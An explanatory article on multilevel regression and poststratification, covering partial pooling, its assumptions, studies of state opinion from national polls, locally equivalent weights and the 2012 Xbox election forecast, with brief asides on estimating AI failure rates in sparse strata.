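# Multilevel regression and poststratification for estimating failure rates in sparse strata

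## How multilevel regression and poststratification works

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) is a statistical method for estimating a rate in many small groups at once and then combining the results into an estimate for the whole population. The regression lets groups with little data share information with the rest, and poststratification weights each group by its size in the population. Gelman and Little (1997) introduced the combination for American pre-election polls in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*. It became widely known after a forecast of the 2012 presidential election from a very unrepresentative sample of Xbox players. Public-health researchers have also adopted it, and Si (2020), in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, mentions its use in tracking Covid-19 infection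 and immunity.

A *cell*, or stratum, is one combination of characteristics, such as white women over 70 in Ohio with a college degree, or new users asking an AI system medical questions in Swahili. The *target population* is the set of people or conversations someone wants to make a claim about, as opposed to those in the sample. In a poll, the rate of interest is usually support for a candidate or policy. For an AI system, it may be a *failure rate*, the share of uses that end in a defined bad outcome such as a harmful reply. In both cases, reweighting an average to a new population requires a rate for every cell, but narrowly defined cells contain very little data.

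### Weighting the cells

*Poststratification* means weighting cell estimates by each cell's share of the target population after the data are in. (In ordinary stratified sampling the researcher fixes the groups beforehand and samples each one separately.) If $N_j$ is the number of members of the target population in cell $j$, and $\hat\theta_j$ is the estimated rate in that cell, the poststratified estimate is

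$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat\theta_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

For a single state or a single language, the sums run only over the cells that belong to it.

Suppose men make up 90% of a sample but half of the population. Support for a proposal is 45% among the men and 55% among the women. The raw sample estimate is 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 55 = 46%. Weighting by the population shares instead gives 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 55 = 50%.

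This correction makes the estimate less precise. If the invented sample has 1,000 people, its 100 women carry half the total weight. Their figure has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance in sampling) of about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for the 900 men. Reweighting therefore raises the standard error of the total from 1.6 points to about 2.6.

Poststratification barely changes the estimate when the groups' shares of the sample are already close to their shares of the population. *Poststratification*, a chapter of the guide to the widely used modelling program Stan, describes an invented university poll of 490 undergraduates, 112 graduate students and 47 continuing-education students, with support at 25%, 40% and 80%. The student body has 20,000, 5,000 and 2,000 members in these groups. Poststratification and the raw average both give 32%, because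 the poll reached the groups in nearly the right proportions.

The formula needs a population count for every cell, which usually comes from a census. In *Bounding MrP*, Marbach (2026) points out that statistical offices often withhold the full cross-tabulation for small areas to protect privacy. They may publish age by gender and education by region, but not all four together. Researchers usually fill the gap by assuming that the characteristics are independent, or by importing their correlations from a national survey. Marbach instead computes the lowest and highest MRP estimates that the published tables allow. Characteristics missing from the census are a harder problem, because the basic version of the method cannot use them to define cells. For example, the survey behind the online tutorial *Introduction to MRP* recorded respondents' religion, but the census data did not.

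The same tutorial divides the population into 12,000 cells by combining fifty states, six age groups, two genders, four ethnic groups and five levels of education. Its sample has 5,000 people, so at least 7,000 cells are empty. Poststratification alone cannot produce an estimate for an empty cell. The usual practice, according to *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019), is to weight on one characteristic at a time, which ignores interactions, or to merge cells until none is empty. Neither suits someone looking for a small group with a high failure rate, since merging may well hide that group.

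### Partial pooling

A *direct estimate* for a cell uses only that cell's data. Using direct estimates for every cell is called *no pooling*, and it gives noisy estimates, and none for empty cells. *Complete pooling* assigns every cell the overall average, which is stable but wrong wherever the cells really differ.

*Partial pooling* combines a cell's own data with data from other cells, relying more on the other cells when the cell has little data. *Know your population and know your model* (Kennedy and Gelman, 2019) describes a continuum from no pooling to complete pooling, and the researcher estimates the position on it from the data along with the rest of the model.

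In the simplest case, with roughly normal sampling error, the partially pooled estimate is a weighted average:

$$\hat\theta_j = w_j\,\bar y_j + (1-w_j)\,m_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + s_j^2}$$

Here $\bar y_j$ is the direct estimate and $m_j$ is the model's prediction for the cell, which in the simplest version is the overall average. The standard deviation $\sigma_b$ measures how far true cell rates typically lie from their predictions, and $s_j$ is the sampling error of the direct estimate. The weight on a cell's own data is the between-cell variance divided by the sum of the between-cell and sampling variances. Si writes the same weight as $1/(1+\delta_j)$, where $\delta_j$ is the sampling variance divided by the between-cell variance. The estimate approaches the direct one as the cell's sample grows and $\delta_j$ falls towards zero, and approaches the prediction as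 the sample shrinks to nothing.

In an invented example, the between-cell standard deviation is 5 points. A cell with about 25 respondents has a sampling error of about 10 points when its rate is near 50%, so its own data get a weight of 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2. A cell with 400 respondents has a sampling error of 2.5 points and a weight of 25 / (25 + 6.25) = 0.8. If the direct estimate is 70% and the model's prediction is 50% in both cells, partial pooling gives 54% for the small cell and 66% for the large one. Statisticians call this movement from the direct estimate towards the model's prediction *shrinkage*. It is 16 points in the small cell and 4 in the large one.

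In Bayesian terms, the normal distribution around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points is the *prior* for each cell, meaning the distribution of plausible rates before taking the cell's own data into account. The *posterior* is the distribution after taking those data into account. For the small cell, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, less than half the direct estimate's 10 points.

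That gain is an average over cells like this one and may not hold for any particular cell. If the small cell's true rate is 70%, its estimate will average around 54% over repeated samples, because four-fifths of the weight is on a prediction that is wrong for that cell. Shrinkage reduces noise but adds bias, which is usually a good tradeoff over many cells, provided that the between-cell standard deviation is about right.

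The between-cell standard deviation can come from the same data. Direct estimates vary partly because cells differ and partly because of sampling noise, and the size of the noise follows from the sample sizes. Suppose that many cells each have a sampling error of 10 points, and that their direct estimates show a standard deviation of 11.2 points. The total variance is then about 125, noise accounts for 100 of it, and the remaining 25 corresponds to a between-cell standard deviation of 5 points. Had the direct estimates varied by only 10 points, nothing would be left over, and the fit would move every cell almost all the way to its prediction. (These numbers are again invented.)

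A Bayesian fit is less crude because it places a prior on the between-cell standard deviation and averages over the values that remain plausible. A handful of groups provides little information about that standard deviation, and the Stan guide warns that such models can be hard to fit without strong priors. The normal approximation also fails for rare events, where most cells contain no cases, so statisticians use models for counts instead.

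Official statisticians used the same compromise before pollsters did, in a field called *small area estimation*. In 1979 Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published a model for income in American places with fewer than 1,000 inhabitants, for which the sample estimates from the 1970 census were very noisy. They combined each place's direct estimate with a regression prediction, giving the direct estimate less weight where its sampling variance was larger. The combined estimates had smaller errors on average than either the direct estimates or county averages used in their place. Ghosh's *Small Area Estimation* lists other uses, including estimates of each state's share of overweight adults and of county crop acreage from satellite data.

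A Fay-Herriot model starts from one summary figure per area, while MRP usually starts from individual answers and divides each area into demographic cells before adding them up. The two methods are still closely related. Si describes the MRP estimate as a population average of the composite estimates used in small area estimation.

### The regression model

In practice MRP seldom pools whole cells towards a single average. The model builds each cell's rate from its characteristics and pools the effects of those characteristics. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual choice is a multilevel logistic regression. With age, education and state as the characteristics it looks like this:

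$$\Pr(y_i = 1) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}\!\left(\alpha + a^{\text{age}}_{k[i]} + a^{\text{educ}}_{e[i]} + a^{\text{state}}_{s[i]}\right)$$

$$a^{\text{age}}_k \sim N(0,\sigma^2_{\text{age}}), \qquad a^{\text{educ}}_e \sim N(0,\sigma^2_{\text{educ}}), \qquad a^{\text{state}}_s \sim N(\gamma x_s,\sigma^2_{\text{state}})$$

The outcome $y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ supports the proposal, or if conversation $i$ fails. The function $\mathrm{logit}^{-1}$ turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and −3 becomes about 5%. The terms $a$ are *varying intercepts*, with one adjustment for each age group, each level of education and each state. Each set of adjustments has its own standard deviation, which controls the pooling within that set, as $\sigma_b$ did above. *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026) uses a model with the same structure, but with a slightly different link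 function and the positive half of a normal distribution as the prior on each standard deviation.

The term $x_s$ is a *cell-level predictor*, a known fact about a cell or group that helps to predict its rate, such as a state's vote at the last election. With this predictor in the model, the estimate for a state with few respondents shrinks towards the average for states that voted similarly, instead of the average for all states.

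This construction greatly reduces the number of parameters. In the Stan guide's example, four age brackets, two sexes, five income brackets and 50 states make 2,000 cells but need only 4 + 2 + 5 + 50 = 61 adjustments. Adding a characteristic with five levels raises the number of cells to 10,000 but the number of adjustments only to 66. Every respondent in Ohio, whatever their age or income, helps to estimate the Ohio adjustment. However, that adjustment is the same for all ages and incomes (on the logit scale), so the model has no separate term for a rate that is high only in one combination. Researchers can add varying intercepts for combinations, as *Introduction to MRP* does for gender with ethnicity, education with age, and education with ethnicity.

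The tutorial models support for letting employers decline to cover abortion in their insurance plans, and it uses a hypothetical survey to explain why the priors matter. Suppose the survey reached only ten Hispanic respondents and none of them agreed. An ordinary regression with a separate coefficient for each ethnic group would drive the Hispanic coefficient to minus infinity, predicting that no Hispanic person agrees. The multilevel model gives a moderate negative adjustment, because the variation among the other ethnic groups makes an enormous one implausible. Similarly, ten conversations without a harmful reply don't show that the failure rate in their stratum is zero.

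The model uses the same sum to estimate an empty cell. If the sample has no Vermonters over 70 without a high-school degree, the model still has adjustments for Vermont, for people over 70 and for people without the degree, each estimated from other respondents. If the sample has no Vermonters at all, the estimated Vermont adjustment is the centre of its prior, which is zero or, with a cell-level predictor, $\gamma x_s$.

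The tutorial's published fit has an intercept of −1.2, a coefficient of 1.6 on the Republican share of the 2016 vote, and adjustments of +0.2 for southern states and −0.1 for western ones. For Alabama, where the Republican share was 64%, the prediction is −1.2 + 1.6 × 0.64 + 0.2 = 0.02 on the logit scale, or about 51% support. For California, with a share of 34%, it is −0.76, or about 32%. These predictions are calculated here from the rounded coefficients, with gender at its midpoint and all other adjustments at zero. They would be the same if the sample had included nobody from Alabama or California but had produced the same coefficients. Individual states departed from such predictions with a standard deviation of about 0.2 on the logit scale, or about 5 percentage points for rates near 50%.

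Such an estimate is an extrapolation, and some samples cannot support it. Kennedy and Gelman point out that a sample of undergraduates contains no information about how the elderly differ, so the method is not suitable for estimating an effect in the whole population from that sample. They also doubt that the method helps much with a sample of around 50 people, because estimates for new groups would be very noisy or would depend strongly on the prior.

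Fitting a Bayesian model by simulation yields thousands of draws from the posterior, each containing a rate for every cell. In the last step, the researcher applies the poststratification formula to each draw separately. The average of the results is the population estimate, and their spread measures its uncertainty.

### The two assumptions

The method depends on the assumptions that sampled units within a cell resemble the unsampled ones, and that cells resemble each other in the way the model specifies.

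To estimate the views of people who never answered, poststratification relies on their resemblance to respondents in the same cell. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) expresses this condition as everyone in a cell having the same chance of entering the sample. Si splits the bias of a raw sample average into two parts. Poststratification removes the part that arises because some cells respond more than others, but not the part that arises because respondents differ from non-respondents within a cell. In the invented poll above, suppose that 55% of the women in the sample support the proposal but only 45% of the women outside it do. The reweighted total of 50% is then about 5 points too high, and recruiting more women in the same way will not reduce the error.

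Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, measured the benefit of pooling in a simulation. They treated about 1.5 million Californian records from a census survey as a complete population, and estimated the share of people with public health coverage in each of 281 areas. They drew a sample of about 7,300 people with known chances of selection, or about 26 per area. Direct estimates from this sample had a root mean squared error of about 13 percentage points. A multilevel model with poststratification, fitted to the same sample, cut the error to under 6 points, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% of the time.

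They then imitated an opt-in web panel that was ten times as large, in which a person's chance of joining depended on income relative to the poverty line, a variable that the models left out. When this dependence was weak, an MRP model that also estimated each cell's chance of inclusion had an error of about 3.5 points, the lowest so far. When the dependence was meant to match typical opt-in panels, the error was 5.5 points, no worse than the model's error on the small sample, but only 32% of the intervals contained the true value. At the strongest setting, the error reached 17 points, larger than that of the direct estimates from 26 people per area, and hardly any intervals contained the true value. The intervals were narrow because the sample was large, and they did not account for the missing variable.

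Resemblance between cells is called *exchangeability*, which in Si's account means that once the predictors are in the model, the remaining differences between cells look like random draws from one distribution. When the predictors are weak, or when a few cells lie far outside that distribution, the model over-shrinks, pulling the estimates for small cells too close to the average. Si's remedies are better predictors, or priors that shrink most cells strongly but let a few remain far from the rest. Another option is to build known structure into the prior. For example, the estimate for people in their thirties can lean more on people in their forties than on people in their seventies.

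In practice, the two assumptions trade off against each other. Dividing the cells more finely, for example by income as well as age and sex, makes it more plausible that the people in each cell are alike. But it also leaves less data per cell, so the result depends more on the assumption that cells resemble each other.

Researchers can partly test whether cells resemble one another by, for example, hiding the data from a few large cells and comparing the model's predictions with the direct estimates. The sample alone is not enough to test whether sampled and unsampled members of the same cell are alike, because, as Kawano and colleagues stress, the correlation between joining a sample and having the outcome is not identifiable without outside information or further assumptions. Kennedy and Gelman note that political pollsters are unusually fortunate because they eventually learn the true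 figure from the election.

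## State opinion estimated from national polls

American pollsters usually sample the whole country, but many political questions concern single states. In a random national sample of 1,500 people, only California and Texas would have more than 100 respondents. Twenty-five states would have fewer than 20 (Buttice and Highton, 2013, *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*). With 20 respondents and evenly divided opinion, the direct estimate for a state has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

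Political scientists used to estimate state opinion by *disaggregation*. To get enough respondents in each state, they merged many national surveys, often covering ten years or more, and averaged the answers by state. This works only for questions that pollsters repeat in nearly the same words, and it hides any change in opinion during those years.

### The first models

Gelman and Little tried MRP on pre-election polls, defining cells by state as well as by the usual demographic characteristics. They used graphs to check the estimates against the state results. They also argued that many existing weighting schemes are forms of poststratification, and that a hierarchical model can handle far more cells than classical methods.

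*Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification* (Park, Gelman and Bafumi, 2004) applied the method to polls from the 1988 and 1992 presidential campaigns. The model's individual-level predictors were sex, race, age and education. It also included state and region, and used each state's vote in the previous presidential election as a state-level predictor.

Complete pooling would drop the state adjustments from such a model. A white college graduate of 40 would have the same probability of voting Republican in Utah as in Massachusetts, and the state estimates would differ only because the states differ in demographic makeup. With no pooling, the estimate for a state with a dozen respondents would depend almost entirely on those dozen. Park and colleagues checked their multilevel model against the state results and reported that it outperformed the models more commonly used in political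 science.

They expected the method to be more useful for measuring opinion on issues than for forecasting elections. But election results don't show what share of Ohioans support a particular abortion law, so testing the method on issues required another benchmark.

### Comparing MRP with disaggregation

Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2009), in *How Should We Estimate Public Opinion in the States?*, merged enough polls to measure support for same-sex marriage and presidential voting directly in each state. They treated those figures as the truth and tried to recover them from smaller samples with both MRP and disaggregation.

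Disaggregation and MRP performed about equally well when the samples were large enough to include a reasonable number of people even from small states. As the samples shrank, disaggregation became much less accurate and MRP barely changed, so the gap was widest at the smallest size, about 1,400 respondents, or roughly one ordinary national poll. Lax and Phillips concluded that MRP estimates from a sample of this size correlate well enough with actual state opinion for research. Disaggregation lost so much accuracy because, by sampling theory, a tenfold cut in the sample multiplies the standard error of every direct estimate by about 3.2.

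With MRP, researchers could use national polls to study questions that they previously could not. In 2010, Kastellec, Lax and Phillips compared senators' votes on ten Supreme Court nominees with opinion in their states, using polls with a median of 2,858 respondents. In 2012, Lax and Phillips estimated state opinion on 39 policies from samples with a median size of 3,010. Reviewing this literature, Caughey and Warshaw (2019) still describe MRP as performing well on samples of a few thousand people and having lower prediction error than disaggregation.

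Earlier work had suggested that the results depended on the question. Warshaw and Rodden (2012) tested MRP on six questions with small samples, and the correlations between the MRP estimates and their baseline ranged from 0.51 to 0.81. The method did better on same-sex marriage, abortion and stem-cell research than on social security, the minimum wage and the environment.

### Eighty-nine survey questions

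Buttice and Highton thought disaggregation was too weak a baseline for judging MRP. With 1,500 respondents, disaggregated state estimates are so noisy that another method can be more accurate and still not be accurate enough to use. They confirmed that MRP was usually more accurate than disaggregation, but they wanted to know how close its estimates came to the true values.

One study tested MRP on 89 policy questions from five large academic surveys conducted between 2000 and 2008. Each question had at least 25,000 respondents, with a median of nearly 33,000. The study treated the respondents to each question as a complete population and took the average answer in each state as that state's true opinion. It then drew 1,500 of those respondents at random and used MRP to estimate opinion in every state, repeating this 200 times for each question. The model used age, education, gender and race,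 along with each state's Republican vote share and its percentage of Evangelical Protestants and Mormons.

This test had two advantages that real polls lack. The samples were random, so respondents did not differ systematically from non-respondents, and the cell counts were exact because they came from the same artificial population.

The average correlation between estimated and true state opinion ranged from 0.09 to 0.91 across the 89 questions, with a median of 0.56, and was below 0.5 for 33 of them. The correlation for a single question also varied from sample to sample, typically with a standard deviation of 0.12, and it varied more on the questions where MRP did badly.

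Correlation measures whether the states come out in the right order, but not whether the figures are right. Buttice and Highton therefore also divided the average error across states by the standard deviation of true state opinion. An error of 5 points is serious if most states lie within 5 points of each other, but less so if they range from 20% to 80%. This standardised error was above 0.75 for nearly half of the questions. If state opinion follows a normal distribution, assigning every state the average of the true state values would give a standardised error of about 0.8 (calculated for this report). On many questions, then, the MRP estimates gave little information about how far a typical state differed from the average.

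Thirteen of the questions concerned abortion, gay rights or stem-cell research. On these "cultural" questions MRP did much better:

| Average over questions | 13 cultural questions | 76 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true state opinion | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Bias, in standard deviations of state opinion | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Error in a single sample, in the same units | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Share of the differences between states that the state-level predictors explain | 63% | 31% |
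| Share of all variation in opinion that lies between states | 2.4% | 0.9% |

The last two rows contain Buttice and Highton's explanation. MRP did badly when the state-level predictors explained little of the variation between states, and when the states differed little. Small differences between states leave less room for error in percentage points, but they also make the states hard to tell apart. For an evenly divided question, the shares in the table correspond to a standard deviation between states of about 8 points on cultural questions and 5 points on the others.

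The strength of the individual-level predictors made little difference, probably because most states have a fairly similar mix of ages, sexes and levels of education, so even a large age gap in opinion creates little difference between states. The three factors together accounted for 92% of the variation in average correlation across questions. The first two tend to occur together, however, so the survey questions alone cannot cleanly separate their effects.

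The design has a weakness in that the "true" figures for small states are noisy. A survey of 30,000 people might contain 95 Vermonters, whose average estimates statewide opinion with a standard error of about 5 points. That is as large as the typical difference between states on the non-cultural questions, and no predictor could anticipate this sampling error. Some of the measured failure may therefore come from noise in the "true" figures. Buttice and Highton answered that such noise would show up as weak state-level predictors, and they measured the strength of those predictors. They also reran the analysis with each state's average ideology as a predictor, which was likely to share the sample's peculiarities because it was calculated from the same respondents, and got nearly identical results.

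Lax and Phillips welcomed the findings in *Mister P* (2013), a post on Gelman's blog, and said they had been urging researchers to use MRP carefully since 2009. They thought the main lesson was the importance of a good model. Buttice and Highton replied in *Being Careful with Multilevel Regression with Poststratification* that even if readers rejected their whole analysis, the question would remain of how confident someone should be in MRP estimates from a single sample of 1,500, or even 3,000. Apart from their own article, they knew of only two published studies that had tested MRP on such samples.

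The two sides partly agreed. Lax and Phillips had tested same-sex marriage, which is among the questions on which Buttice and Highton also found MRP accurate. But a researcher with one poll on a new question cannot look up how strongly the state-level predictors are related to true opinion on it.

### Predictors and unusual states

State-level predictors matter so much because of how the pooling formula weights the data. With 20 respondents in a state, the sampling variance is about 125 (in squared percentage points). If states typically lie 4 points from the model's prediction, the variance between states is 16. The state's own data then get a weight of 16 / (16 + 125), or about 0.11, and the prediction gets the other 0.89.

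The degree of pooling determines how far an estimate moves from the state's own data towards the value the predictors give. Without state-level predictors, pooling removes most of the real differences between small states along with the noise. Studies by Lax and Phillips and by Warshaw and Rodden found that pooling towards the overall average did not account for MRP's good results, and that adding predictors, especially geographic ones, improved those results.

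Estimates are least accurate for states where opinion differs most from what the predictors suggest. Suppose that support for a proposal is 50% nationally but 65% in a small state with 20 respondents, and that the model uses the 4-point standard deviation above. If a good predictor puts the state at 62%, the estimate will average about 62% over repeated samples. If weak predictors put it at 51%, the estimate will average about 53%. The model's 95% interval around an estimate of 53% would run from about 45% to 60%, which excludes the true value.

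The interval is too narrow for this state because its width reflects how far states typically lie from their predictions, and this state lies farther than most. More national polling helps slowly, since the state would need about 156 respondents, almost eight times as many as it has now, before its own data had half the weight in the estimate. The same problem arises in estimating an AI system's failure rate in a rarely used language. Unless some known fact about the language helps to predict failures, the estimate will mostly reflect how the system performs in other languages.

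### Letting effects interact

The models described so far only add up their adjustments, and this assumes that the gap between young and old is the same in every state. In *Deep Interactions with MRP*, Yair Ghitza and Andrew Gelman (2013) relaxed this assumption by adding varying adjustments for combinations of characteristics, such as each ethnic group in each state. They estimated turnout and vote choice in small subgroups at the 2004 and 2008 presidential elections.

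The model estimates how much these adjustments vary, as it does for the others. Its estimates of voting stay close to those of the additive model if the ethnic gap is similar in every state, but can reflect differences between states that an additive model would miss. Researchers can therefore include many interactions without deciding beforehand which ones matter.

However, each combination has much less data than a whole state. With four ethnic groups and 50 states there are 200 combinations, so a poll of 1,500 people has an average of seven or eight respondents in each, and many combinations of small groups and small states have none. As an invented example, suppose that support in one combination is 10 points above what the separate adjustments for ethnicity and state would predict, and that combinations typically differ from such predictions by 5 points. With eight respondents, the combination's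 own data get a weight of about 0.07, so on average the estimate recovers less than 1 of the 10 points. Recovering 5 points would take about 100 respondents in that combination, and getting 100 in all 200 combinations would take 20,000 people, even if they were spread evenly.

An interaction term therefore lets the model capture an unusual combination, but in a small sample it may barely change the estimate. This may not matter much for estimating a state's overall opinion, because errors in different cells can cancel out, but it matters a great deal for estimating one particular cell.

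### Tracing an estimate back to respondents

Ordinary survey weights make it easy to see how much each respondent contributes to an estimate. *Raking*, a standard method, adjusts the weights until the weighted sample matches the target population on chosen characteristics such as age and sex. The estimate is then a weighted average of the answers, so the total weight of respondents from Texas shows how much Texas contributes.

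An MRP estimate from a logistic regression has no such list of weights. Changing one respondent's answer shifts the coefficients and the amount of pooling, and the effect depends on everybody else's answers. Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, get around this by asking how much the estimate would move if one answer changed very slightly. For respondent $i$ in a sample of $n$ people, the locally equivalent weight is

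$$w_i = n\,\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial y_i} = n\,\mathrm{Cov}(\eta_i,\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the MRP estimate and $y_i$ is the respondent's answer. The second expression makes the method practical because the researcher can calculate all the weights from the existing posterior draws without fitting the model again. Each draw from the Bayesian fit implies a log-odds of support for the respondent, $\eta_i$, and a population figure, $\theta$. The respondent's weight is large and positive if the two tend to be high in the same draws, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

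The weight of a group is the sum of its respondents' weights. Suppose the respondents from one state have a total weight of 300 in a survey of 6,000 people. If support among them rose by 2 points, the MRP estimate would rise by about 2 × 300 / 6,000, or 0.1 points.

Giordano and colleagues compared raking with MRP on five national polls on same-sex marriage from 2004, which Kastellec, Lax and Phillips had used in an introduction to MRP. The polls had 6,341 respondents, of whom 33% supported same-sex marriage. (People without an opinion counted as not supporting it.) Raking gave an estimate of 35% for California, and MRP gave 46%. Raking weighted respondents from the whole country to match California's demographic mix, without using geographic information. The MRP model included state, region, each state's share of religious conservatives and its vote for John Kerry.

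The weights confirmed that the two methods used the polls very differently. California's own respondents counted for much more under MRP. Many other states had negative total weights, with the largest negative weights in the Midwest, so slightly higher support there would have *lowered* the estimate for California. When the target was Missouri instead, California and Pennsylvania were among the states with negative weights. State-level predictors in a regression can produce negative weights. For example, if support rises in states where Kerry did badly, the estimated link between Kerry's vote and support weakens, and the prediction for a strongly pro-Kerry state falls.

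MRP made more use of geography than raking did, but its estimates varied more across repeated samples. The estimated standard deviation of its California figure was nearly three times that of the raking figure. MRP also did worse on *covariate balance*, which measures how closely the weighted sample matches the target population's characteristics. For several age and education groups, the MRP-weighted sample was less like California than the unweighted sample was. If support in one of those groups changed slightly, the MRP estimate for California would not move by the right amount.

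Poor balance doesn't prove the 46% is wrong. Giordano and colleagues show that even a correctly specified logistic regression can fail to balance its own predictors. Their weights are also exact only for very small changes in the answers. When they simulated larger changes in one of the unbalanced education groups, the weights poorly predicted how the estimate moved, and they don't yet know why the approximation failed in these polls.

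The approximation worked much better in another of their examples, a Twitter survey of 4,364 married women, from which they estimated that 29% of such women in the United States had kept their surname. The weights showed poor balance for women who had married since 2009 and had more than a bachelor's degree. In this group, 56% had kept their names, compared with 41% of the others, and the original model had no interaction between education and decade of marriage. Even so, its predictions for the group were correct on average to within 0.2 percentage points. Adding the interaction greatly improved the balance but barely changed the national estimate.

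## The 2012 Xbox election poll

Political scientists had used MRP mainly to reduce noise in state estimates from national polls, which were small but roughly representative of Americans. The Xbox poll was one of the largest election panels ever run, but its respondents differed greatly from the electorate. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues used MRP to correct the resulting bias in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, which was posted as a preprint in 2013 and published in 2015.

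Pollsters had distrusted such samples since 1936. That year, *Literary Digest* magazine collected more than two million postal replies, mostly from car owners, telephone owners and its own subscribers, and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt in a landslide. Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont. George Gallup and other pollsters predicted the result reasonably well from much smaller representative samples.

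Representative sampling had become much harder by 2012. By one measure, the response rate to polls that dial random telephone numbers had fallen from 36% in 1997 to 9%. Pollsters could still choose numbers at random, but the people who answered were a self-selected minority.

### The sample

The researchers ran a daily poll on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform for the last 45 days of the campaign between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. Players received no invitation and had to find the poll themselves. Each day it had three to five questions, always including whom the player would vote for if the election were held that day. Players could answer once a day. Before their first poll, they gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party identification, ideology and 2008 vote.

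The poll produced 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people, more than 30,000 of whom took part at least five times. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 were 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. Obama won about 52% of the *two-party vote*, which leaves out votes for minor candidates, whereas the raw answers pointed to a landslide for Romney.

### From answers to voting intention

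Wang and colleagues combined two sexes, four races, four age groups, four levels of education, 51 states (counting the District of Columbia), three party identifications, three ideologies and three 2008 votes. This gave 176,256 cells, or about one for every two respondents. They fitted a separate model for each day, using the answers from that day and the three days before. If interviews were spread evenly over the campaign, each model used about 67,000 interviews, so most cells were empty.

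For each day they fitted two multilevel logistic regressions. The first estimated the probability $p_j$ that someone in cell $j$ supported either Obama or Romney, as opposed to another candidate or nobody. The second used only the supporters of those two and estimated the probability $q_j$ that they preferred Obama. With $N_j$ voters in each cell, Obama's share of two-party support is

$$\frac{\sum_j N_j\,p_j\,q_j}{\sum_j N_j\,p_j}$$

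If 90% of the people in a hypothetical cell support either Obama or Romney, and 60% of them support Obama, then Obama has 54% of the cell and Romney has 36%.

Each regression had 74 varying intercepts, one for each level of the eight characteristics. The models included Obama's 2008 vote share in each state as a predictor and had no interactions. To save computing time, the researchers fit the models by approximate maximum likelihood instead of full Bayesian simulation.

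The weights had to come from a source that recorded party identification and past vote, which the census bureau's population survey does not. Wang and colleagues used the 2008 exit polls, which had 101,638 respondents. They chose 2008 over 2012 because the 2008 data would have been available during the 2012 campaign, although this meant ignoring four years of demographic change. The exit polls had fewer respondents than the model had cells, so at least 74,000 cells contained no exit-poll respondent. Such data can give good weights for broad groups, but not for single cells.

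### From voting intention to votes

The result of these steps is an estimate of how the electorate would have answered the question on a particular day. Turning it into a forecast took a separate model, which Wang and colleagues call *calibration* and which is not part of MRP. Incumbents tend to do better on election day than in the polls, and large early leads tend to shrink. To allow for this, the researchers collected conventional polls from the 2000, 2004 and 2008 campaigns and compared them with the results. Their national model was

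$$y = a_0 + a_1 x + a_2\,|x|\,x + a_3\,t\,x + \eta$$

Here $y$ is the incumbent party's final vote share minus 50%, $x$ is its share in the polls $t$ days before the election, also minus 50%, and $\eta$ is the error. The term with $|x|\,x$ shrinks large leads towards an even race, and the term with $t$ lets the relationship change as the election approaches. A second model did the same for the states and allowed their errors to be correlated.

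Calibration made the confidence bands much wider and changed the predicted winner in North Carolina. On the day before the election, the calibrated forecast gave Obama an 88% chance of winning and a median of 312 electoral votes, and he won 332. Wang and colleagues thought the forecast gave too much probability to extreme outcomes, probably because the calibration model did not fully capture the correlation between state results.

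The calibration limits what we can learn from the forecast about unrepresentative data. It relied entirely on conventional polls, and three elections provide only three national results. The accuracy figures people usually quote for the Xbox poll come from the MRP estimates before calibration.

### Accuracy

On the day before the election, the MRP estimate of Obama's two-party support was 0.6 percentage points from the result. In the last few days, the MRP estimates were closer to the result than the average of conventional polls published by Pollster.com. Across the 51 state contests, the mean error was 2.5 points and the median was 1.8. A later chapter by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, gives the same figures in its summary of the 2015 article.

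No official result exists for groups such as older women, so Wang and colleagues compared their estimates with the 2012 exit poll. The median gap was 1.5 percentage points for groups defined by one characteristic and 2.4 points for 149 groups defined by two. Among women aged 65 and over, whom a poll on a games console seems unlikely to reach, the Xbox estimate was 49.5% and the exit-poll figure was 48.5%. The largest gaps were in small groups such as liberal Republicans, for which both sources are less reliable.

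Among the 30 largest of these groups, the median gap was 1.9 points, but the errors were systematic. The Xbox estimate of Obama's support was too high in 20 groups and too low in six. It was 7 points too high among white moderates and 5 points too high among white independents, but 2 points too low among conservative men. For white men and white women, it was about 3 points too high. White voters were most of the electorate, so errors in other groups or in the weights must have offset these for the national figure to come within 0.6 points. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the estimates for its parts are accurate.

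### Why the adjustment worked

Much of the correction to the poll's estimates came from adjusting for party identification and past vote. A hypothetical example shows why these variables help even when people in the same demographic cell differ in their willingness to answer. Suppose half the members of a cell are Democrats, 95% of whom support Obama, and half are Republicans, 5% of whom do, so his true support is 50%. Suppose also that his supporters are 20% more likely than his opponents to answer the poll.

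If the poll doesn't record party, the estimate for this cell is 54.5%, which is 4.5 points too high. Recording party lets the researcher split the cell in two, with estimates of 95.8% for Democrats and 5.9% for Republicans, which average 50.9% with equal weights. The same selection continues inside the smaller cells, but it has much less effect because nearly everyone within each one agrees.

These two variables can also cause problems. If a voter who switches from Obama to Romney also starts to call himself a Republican, weighting by party would hide a real change of opinion. The Xbox poll reduced this risk by asking about party only once, when a person joined. Gelman and colleagues add that party identification usually changes more slowly than voting intention.

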